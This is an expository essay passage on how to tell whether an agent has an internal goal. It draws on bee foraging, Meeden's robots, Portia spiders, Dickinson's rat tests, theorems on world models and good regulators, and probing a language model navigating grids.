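| Flowers visited | Minutes away | Energy spent | Net gain | Net gain per minute | Net gain per unit spent |
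|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 25 | 75 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 30 | 45 | 155 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 50 | 100 | 300 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

Whether a bee counts as optimal depends on the measure, even when her behaviour stays the same. A bee that fills her crop is optimal if we measure energy gained per minute, and one that stops at 20 flowers achieves 86 per cent of the best rate. If we instead measure energy gained per unit of energy used, the bee that stops at 20 flowers is optimal and the one that fills her crop achieves 87 per cent of the best.

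A biologist who chooses the measure of success after watching the bees can usually find one on which they do well. This is a milder version of the problem that an observer can invent a goal to fit any policy. Choosing the measure beforehand prevents the biologist from adjusting it to fit the bees' behavior, but it could still be the wrong measure.

It helps to choose the measure for a reason independent of the behaviour being judged. Suppose that foragers wear out through effort, and that our invented bee can use 9,000 units of energy in her life. If she stops at 20 flowers, she makes 200 trips and brings home 31,000 units. If she fills her crop, she makes 90 trips and brings home 27,000. Now suppose instead that she dies after 9,000 minutes of foraging, whatever she carries. She then brings home 46,500 units if she stops at 20 flowers and 54,000 if she fills her crop. The right measure therefore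 depends on what ends a forager's career, which biologists can investigate separately, for instance by making some bees work harder and recording how long they live. They could then predict how much bees will carry from flowers at a new distance before observing them.

### Withholding the goal from a robot

In *Towards Planning*, Meeden (1994) kept the standard of success the same and changed the information the robot received about it. Her first robot lived in a simulated corridor with a light in the middle. It could move left or right, feel the walls and sense how bright the light was. Its task was to alternate between approaching the light and moving away until it was near a wall. A small neural network learned from punishments the robot received whenever it touched a wall, stood still or moved the wrong way for its current task. The network had a short-term memory, so it was slightly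 more than reactive.

In one version, an input continuously indicated the network's current task. In another, the input came on for a single step when the task changed. In a third, the network received no task signal, although the punishments still depended on the current task. Meeden later repeated the experiment with a simulation of a real toy car in a box with a light in one corner. She trained the car's network both by adjusting it after each action and by simulated evolution. The scores are the percentage of actions punished, so lower is better.

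| Signal about the current task | Corridor, untrained | Corridor, trained | Corridor, tasks in random order | Car, adjusted after each action | Car, evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 78.8 | 37.2 | 50.7 | 41.2 | 48.0 |
| One step | 78.0 | 11.3 | 38.1 | 62.6 | 46.3 |
| None | 83.7 | 15.6 | 45.7 | 56.2 | 48.7 |

In the first corridor, robots that received no signal indicating their task did better on average than robots that received one constantly. A robot with a constant signal typically learned to go one way to approach the light and the other way to leave it. If it passed the light without stopping close enough, the signal kept sending it the same way, and it got stuck bumping against the wall. The robots with no signal mostly learned to go in one direction until they hit a wall and then turn round.

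That simple strategy works because the robot passes the light each time it crosses the corridor, and the task changes to "move away" as it does so, when the robot is already moving away. When Meeden put the tasks in random order and moved the robot to a new place for each one, the robots with no signal went from 15.6 per cent to 45.7 per cent. The regular alternation had given them much of the information that the signal would have provided. Comparison with an untrained network doesn't reveal this, because untrained networks do so badly that any sensible strategy looks good beside them. A better baseline for the first corridor would be a two-line rule that turns the robot round at each wall. It would probably have scored about as well as the trained networks with no signal, and better than the average network with a constant signal.

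The ranking was reversed for the toy car when Meeden adjusted its network after each action, with the constant signal best and the one-step signal worst. In the larger box, the car could need hundreds of actions to complete a task early in training, so a signal that lasted one step was easy to miss. With simulated evolution, the signal made no significant difference. Someone who had run only one of these experiments could have drawn a general conclusion, contradicted by the others, about whether robots need to be told their goals. Meeden did only five training runs for each kind of signal with the first method and three with the second, so these results are uncertain.

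The percentage of actions punished is also an awkward measure for a car. Some networks learned to drive away from the light at first and then reverse towards it in a long turn, much as drivers do when they turn round in a narrow street. Under this measure, the first part of the manoeuvre counts as a series of mistakes.

For simulated evolution, Meeden needed a single score that combined several aims. She gave 50 points for completing a task and subtracted 7 for touching a wall, 2 for standing still and 1 for moving the wrong way. By this scoring, completing one task makes up for seven collisions. She acknowledges that these numbers reflect her own bias about the task. The final test counted every punished action equally, so it used a different weighting from the one used to evolve the networks. A researcher can partly address this problem by recalculating the results with several weightings.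 If the same network always scores best, the choice of weights doesn't matter. Otherwise, someone has to decide how bad a collision is compared with a late arrival, which more data about the car won't settle.

Short trials were a problem here too. During evolution, Meeden scored each network on two runs of 50 actions from random starting points. A network that drove in circles could score very well if both runs started near the light, so such networks survived. In one run from farther away, a network that drove in a star pattern still hadn't reached the light after 300 actions. For the final comparison, Meeden tested every network from the same 100 randomly chosen starting situations, which made lucky starts matter much less. But each test still lasted only 50 actions, too few to distinguish a slow network from one that would never reach the light.

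Some networks trained without the signal still developed something like an internal goal. Meeden examined the five car networks that she had trained without the signal by adjusting them after each action. Two had developed, on their own, an internal unit whose activity peaked when the car completed the task of reaching the light. The percentage of actions punished did not reveal this.

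## When does success require an internal goal after all?

Meeden's networks suggest that an internal goal may sometimes be useful, but whether an agent ever needs one is harder to settle. Kirsh answered Brooks by looking for tasks that a robot without explicit representations couldn't do.

### What creatures without concepts can do

Kirsh's argument was about concepts, not representations in general. He noticed that the wires in Brooks's robots carry signals that vary with features of the surroundings, such as edges. If that is enough for representation, the robots already represent their surroundings, but having a concept takes more. A creature with the concept *red* can recognise what red apples and red paint have in common, and can consider whether something else might be red.

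Kirsh granted that walking, running, juggling, tying shoelaces and even solving jigsaw puzzles need no concepts. A jigsaw player has to look closely at the pieces but doesn't need to think ahead, because placing one piece correctly never prevents the player from placing another. In Kirsh's view, a reactive creature can succeed if it can perceive enough cues from where it is and if no move that looks good now leaves it stuck later.

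He listed five kinds of task that usually fail these conditions:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour the creature has to predict;
- preparing for things it can't yet sense;
- following advice or a recipe, which doesn't describe the world from the creature's own viewpoint;
- solving problems, such as how much paper a parcel needs;
- creative activities such as conversation, which the surroundings don't dictate.

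Making tea for guests combines both sorts of task. Pouring and stirring can be reactive, but somebody first has to work out how many cups to put on the tray.

Kirsh added arguments from perception, learning and control. A robot that backs out of a dead end has to recognise places it now sees from the other side, so it needs a record of them that doesn't depend on viewpoint. A robot that finds drinks cans by looking for a streak of red can't apply the same skill to a coffee cup unless it represents something that cans and cups share. A robot whose usual remedies have failed needs some understanding of why they normally work, as a radio repairer does when the standard adjustments don't help.

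These arguments support having a model of the world, which is different from having a goal. Only one part of Kirsh's argument about control concerns goals directly. He imagined a robot whose desires build up like charge in a capacitor, so that at a refrigerator it takes a drink if thirst is strongest and food if hunger is. He doubted that this could work for a creature with many desires. He himself would choose a voucher for a five-course lunch over an unappetising breakfast. He thought an agent has to represent what it wants before it can weigh one desire against another.

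Tyrrell's simulated animal weakens this argument, since its best controller found good compromises among many needs without deliberating about any of them. But those compromises were about the next step. The voucher is a harder case because its value depends on a lunch that the creature can't see or smell.

A designer could still build in responses to vouchers and everything else the robot might meet. Kirsh anticipated this reply, and answered that the robot would need an enormous number of built-in responses and that the designer would have used concepts to work them out. That is a good reason not to build a household robot this way. It shows that success without representation can take a huge amount of design work, but it doesn't prove that a reactive agent can't succeed.

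### A spider that takes detours

*Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, is perhaps the best example of apparent planning in an animal with a very small brain. It often takes a roundabout route to its prey, even when it loses sight of the prey on the way, and it seems to study the terrain before setting off. Okasha reports an explanation that involves no planning, in which the spider chooses its direction at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision, and this rule leads it along the most direct route. He concludes that explaining the detour by the spider's beliefs and desires would be anthropomorphic and would make the behavior harder to understand.

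An older explanation of jumping spiders' detours was similar. According to Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), Hill argued in 1979 that the detours required no great insight. In Hill's account, a spider with no straight path to its prey headed for nearby objects that would tend to bring it closer. Tarsitano and Jackson point out that the detours in the early experiments were short and simple.

Later experiments made the detours harder. In *Scanning and route selection in the jumping spider Portia labiata*, Tarsitano and Andrew (1999) offered spiders two routes, one with a gap. The spiders looked over both and then took the complete one. A rule about horizontal lines might explain that choice too, since a gap interrupts the line.

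It is harder to apply to an experiment described in *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020), a review of research on *Portia*. A spider stood on a tower from which it could see two boxes, one with lures made from dead spiders and the other with pieces of leaf. Each box had its own walkway. To reach the lures, the spider had to climb down and walk directly away from them to the start of the correct walkway. The experimenters emptied both boxes once the spider had left the tower. Each spider had one trial and no training, yet 251 spiders chose the walkway to the box that had held the lures and 15 chose the other.

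By the time these spiders chose, nothing in view indicated which box had held the prey. They must therefore have carried some information down from the tower, which a purely reactive agent can't do. But they needn't have remembered the prey. A spider could choose correctly by following a walkway with its eyes from the lures back to the pole where the walkway begins, then remembering that pole just long enough to head for it.

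Other experiments suggest that *Portia* does remember its prey. In one, a spider faced a lure for 30 seconds before a shutter hid the lure for 90 seconds. If the experimenters replaced the lure with one of a different species or colour during that time, fewer spiders attacked when the shutter rose. Turning the same kind of lure to a new angle made no detectable difference. A later review, *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention*, treats the result as a demonstration of visual working memory. In another experiment, spiders saw some prey, lost sight of it during a detour, and saw prey again up to 21 minutes later. They were less likely to finish the detour if one prey item had become two, or two had become four, but a change from three to six had no significant effect.

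Cross and colleagues conclude that *Portia* uses internal representations to plan before it acts. The evidence for representation is good. Whether the spider represents the prey as something to *get* is less clear. Finding more prey than before discouraged the spiders just as finding less did, which would be odd if they were comparing the scene with a stored desire for food. They may have been checking whether the world was as they had left it. (Extra spiders could also mean extra danger, since *Portia*'s prey sometimes eat *Portia*.)

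### Dickinson's two tests

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two tests for separating goal-directed actions from habits. Okasha explains them using a rat that has learned to press a lever for food.

Dickinson's *goal criterion* is that the action must depend on whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal. An experimenter can test this by devaluing the food, for instance by conditioning the rat to dislike it. If the rat keeps pressing the lever, the pressing is a habit.

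Suppose 20 rats have learned to press a lever for sugar. In a different cage, the experimenter gives ten of them sugar followed by a drug that makes them ill, so they develop an aversion to sugar. All 20 then return to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

| Presses per minute | Rats that went off sugar | Other rats | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 9 | 9 | Habit |
| Result B | 3 | 9 | Mostly goal-directed, perhaps with some habit left |

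The experimenter withholds the sugar during the test because, if pressing still delivered it, the rats could taste it, dislike it and gradually press less. A creature with no stored goal could learn to do that. In result B, the rats press less before pressing has had any unpleasant consequence.

Dickinson's *instrumental criterion* is that the action must be sensitive to whether it causes the outcome. If the food starts to depend on a different action, the animal must be able to learn this. Dickinson argued that rats meet both criteria.

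Okasha, like several earlier critics, thinks the instrumental criterion is too strict. An animal needs causal knowledge to reason "if I were to do x, I would get y". But it might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to reason that way, so failing to learn the new arrangement wouldn't prove that it has no goals. He prefers the vaguer criterion that the behaviour should be so flexible and complex that we can't feasibly explain it without beliefs and desires.

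Dickinson's second test does rule out one alternative explanation, however. A rat that dislikes sugar might also dislike a lever that reminds it of sugar, and so avoid the lever without any idea of what pressing it does. Such a rat would pass the first test, but to pass the second it would have to connect a particular action with its result.

A very simple mechanism may also be enough to pass the second test. Cross and colleagues describe an experiment in which *Portia* had to escape from an island in a tray of water by leaping or swimming. The experimenters randomly chose which method would work, then made waves that pushed the spider forwards if it used that method and back if it didn't. Spiders that had succeeded usually used the same method again, and those that had failed usually switched. This behaviour tracks whether an action causes an outcome, but the rule "repeat what worked and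 otherwise switch" would produce it with only one remembered result. Okasha's objection is right about what the test requires of an animal with goals, but a defender of the test should also worry that an animal without causal knowledge could easily pass a simple version of it.

The cleaning robot fails both tests. If its owner starts fitting a fresh battery every evening, the robot no longer needs its charger, but it still drives there whenever its gauge falls to T. It also never learns that driving to an unplugged charger doesn't work.

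### Agents that can achieve many goals

Experiments on animals can only test a few goals at a time. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove what must be true of any agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals. Their agent takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as "reach the workshop, then switch on the lamp", or a choice between sequences, such as "repair the machine or find an engineer". A goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

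The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For example, if δ = 0.25 and the best agent could achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, this agent has to achieve it at least 60 per cent of the time.

Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only the agent's policy can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

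|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ), for n greater than 1.

A full set of such estimates is a world model, since it predicts how the environment will respond to any sequence of actions. When P = 0.5, an agent that is perfect at goals of depth 51 gives estimates within 0.1. So does an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at goals of depth 501. But when P = 0.01, the error for the perfect agent at depth 51 can be as large as 0.02, twice the probability, so an agent can do well without having learned much about unlikely outcomes.

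The proof relies on giving the agent choices between goals. Suppose each press of a button opens a door with an unknown probability, and the agent must commit to one of two goals: the door opens at most k times in 50 presses, or it opens more than k times. A competent agent commits to the more likely one. If it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 35, the probability that a press opens the door is about 35/50, or 0.7. An observer can estimate this from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent or having it state a probability.

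An agent that pursues only immediate goals can succeed without knowing exactly how likely each action is to work. To open a door on the next step, it needs to know only which of two buttons is more likely to work. It presses the first button whether the buttons' chances of working are 90 and 20 per cent or 30 and 20 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover useful bounds on these probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal for immediate goals, though such an agent may still know them.

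The method was also tested on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n. The result may therefore hold under weaker conditions than the proof requires, although the test environment was small and fully observable. The theorem also assumes full observability, and an environment whose rules don't change.

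Richens and colleagues present their result as an answer to Brooks, because it implies that any general agent must have learned how its world works. The answer is weaker than it may sound because, as they acknowledge, the theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A giant table listing the right action for every history and goal would also encode a model.

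The theorem also doesn't show that successful agents must develop goals, since it starts with agents that receive a goal as an input. That assumption matters more for judging success than the conclusion does. If only the input changes, the agent works towards something else, as Shakey did when its operators gave it a different goal. The cleaning robot has one fixed policy and no such input, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, however well it keeps itself charged.

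### Does every good regulator contain a model?

The cleaning robot might still need a model simply because it is a regulator, which is anything that keeps something within limits. In 1970, the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in the title of a paper that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The claim would cover thermostats, animals and cleaning robots with a single task. Conant and Ashby concluded that it was pointless to design a regulator without first making a model.

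Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't establish this. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) say in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that it covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", and that it counts a regulator as a model if the regulator behaves like a simplified version of the system. Richens and colleagues are more critical. They read Conant and Ashby as proving that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator always responds to the same state with the same action, and then calling that policy a model. By that definition, a policy that gave the same response to every state would also be a model.

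Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem that does cover every good regulator. The good set G contains all the combined states of agent and environment that an observer counts as acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a set of states R that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The set V(π) that we used to judge survival is the largest such R when G is the viable region.

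For each internal state x of the agent, the observer can then define a belief:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R},

where y is a state of the environment. In words, an agent in state x "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that would keep the pair inside R. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change as a reasonable person's would. After an action and a new sensor reading, the new belief includes every possibility that the old belief, the action and the reading leave open.

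Take the cleaning robot with T = 7, which stays viable as long as its charge c is at least d + 1, where d is its distance from the charger. Its attributed belief is that d is at most c − 1. With 4 units left, it "believes" that it is no more than 3 steps from the charger. It takes a step towards the charger, has 3 units left, and now "believes" that it is no more than 2 steps away, which is just what a person would conclude. (Virgo and colleagues prove the theorem for systems with only one possible next state. A wandering robot needs the version with several, to which they say the results would extend easily.)

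The robot has no sensor for distance and never uses a belief about it. If its owner carries it across the room when it has 4 units left, the belief attributed to it becomes false, but nothing in the robot registers a surprise. Virgo and colleagues accept this kind of result. They hold that the beliefs belong to an observer's interpretation as much as to the system, although the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real.

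The interpretation can be trivial. A doorstop regulates a door, but it has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues place many simple robots and animals between the two, and the cleaning robot belongs nearer the doorstop. They reject Conant and Ashby's advice to designers because a designer can build a good doorstop without modelling doors.

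The observer also chooses the good set. An observer who counted a dead battery as the acceptable outcome could apply the theorem to a robot that reliably ran itself down, and would attribute a different goal to it. The theorem can show what an agent would have to believe if it had a certain goal, but it isn't evidence that the agent has one.

### Looking inside a language model

Behavioural scores can't settle whether an agent has an internal goal, since agents that work differently inside can have the same policy. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both the behaviour and the internal states of one agent, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. The agent had to move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time. The prompt showed the entire grid as text, so the agent didn't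 need to explore.

The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like. The agent chose fewer optimal moves as the grids got larger and denser. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't just favouring certain directions.

Arghal and colleagues then added keys and doors. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

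To study the model's internal states, they trained probes, small classifiers that try to read information from the numbers a network computes as it runs. One probe predicted what was in each grid square with about 70 per cent accuracy, and up to 75.7 per cent on 11-by-11 grids, though it often missed walls. Its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids. A simpler, linear probe was only 39.1 per cent accurate on the 11-by-11 grids. A powerful probe may compute some of the decoded information itself, and Richens and colleagues warn that it can be unclear whether a decoded model is in the agent, the probe or the two together.

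Arghal and colleagues used a second probe to predict the agent's next ten moves. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, which is low but far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. It predicted sequences this long less accurately after the reasoning. Accuracy in decoding the map also fell, from 75 to 60 per cent. They suggest that reasoning shifts the model's internal states away from the layout of the grid and towards the next move.

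They then checked whether each move was optimal on the real grid and whether it was optimal on the map they had decoded from the model, and compared the results.

| Grids | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
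| Few walls (density 0.2) | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Maze-like (density 1.0) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over the grid sizes, 57.9 per cent of the mistakes were optimal moves on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Behaviour alone couldn't distinguish between these explanations for the bird of prey that always wounds its victims. But some mistakes would fit an inaccurate map by chance, because two of the four moves are often optimal in an open grid. In the mazes, where usually only one move is good, the decoded map accounts for far fewer mistakes.

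The decoded map also predicts the agent's moves slightly worse than the real grid does, which counts against the idea that the agent acts on that map. Arghal and colleagues think this happened because they reduced a blurred map to one position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid. But extra candidates are bound to help, because more moves are optimal for at least one of ten possible goals than for a single goal.

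A better test is to alter the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes. In preliminary experiments, the team replaced some of the model's internal numbers with those from a run in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. The swap affected the choice of move only when they changed every layer of the network at once, and only at the part of the text that described the grid or immediately before the answer. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had detected the map had no effect. The probes found information about the goal's location, but nobody has shown that this particular information guides the agent.

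The study gives good evidence that the model represents the position of the goal square, but it could do so without treating the square as a goal. The behavioural tests are better evidence that it does treat the square as a goal, because the agent reached the square named in the prompt by many routes and fetched a key when it needed one. These tests also revealed the agent's attraction to useless keys, which the map probe had no category for.

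### A robot that has to remember where it is going

Suppose a delivery robot hears either "kitchen" or "office" at the front door, equally often. It then drives along a corridor to a junction that looks the same whichever word it heard. The kitchen is to the left, the office is to the right, and only the first room it enters counts. A reactive robot turns left with some probability p, regardless of the word, so its chance of success is

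½p + ½(1 − p) = ½.

Changing p makes no difference. A robot that regularly does better must carry information from the door to the junction. If a sign at the junction showed the destination, a reactive robot could succeed every time by following it. So the robot needs an inner state only because the destination varies and nothing it can sense at the junction indicates which one is right.

The stored state might still mean "turn left" rather than "go to the kitchen". An engineer can find out by blocking the left-hand corridor. A robot that has stored a turn will be stuck, while one that has stored a destination may find another way round. If changing the stored state from "kitchen" to "office" also makes the robot head for the office from wherever it is, the stored state is an internal goal. *Portia* chose correctly after its prey had disappeared, but those trials didn't establish whether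 it had stored the prey as its goal or only which pole to climb.

Even reliable success at a single, unchanging task is much weaker evidence of an internal goal, because a designer or natural selection can fix the right response to each reading in advance, as with the insect's reflex under an open sky. A near-optimal score isn't strong evidence either, since Littman's agent came very close to the best possible total without any memory. Even an agent that beats every memoryless policy may have no goal. Loch and Singh's agent did much better when it used its previous reading, but that reading only gave it more information about its location, not about where it should go.

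Finding an internal goal doesn't settle whether the agent has succeeded. If the delivery robot mishears "office" as "kitchen" and drives to the kitchen, it has achieved its stored goal but hasn't delivered the parcel to the person in the office.
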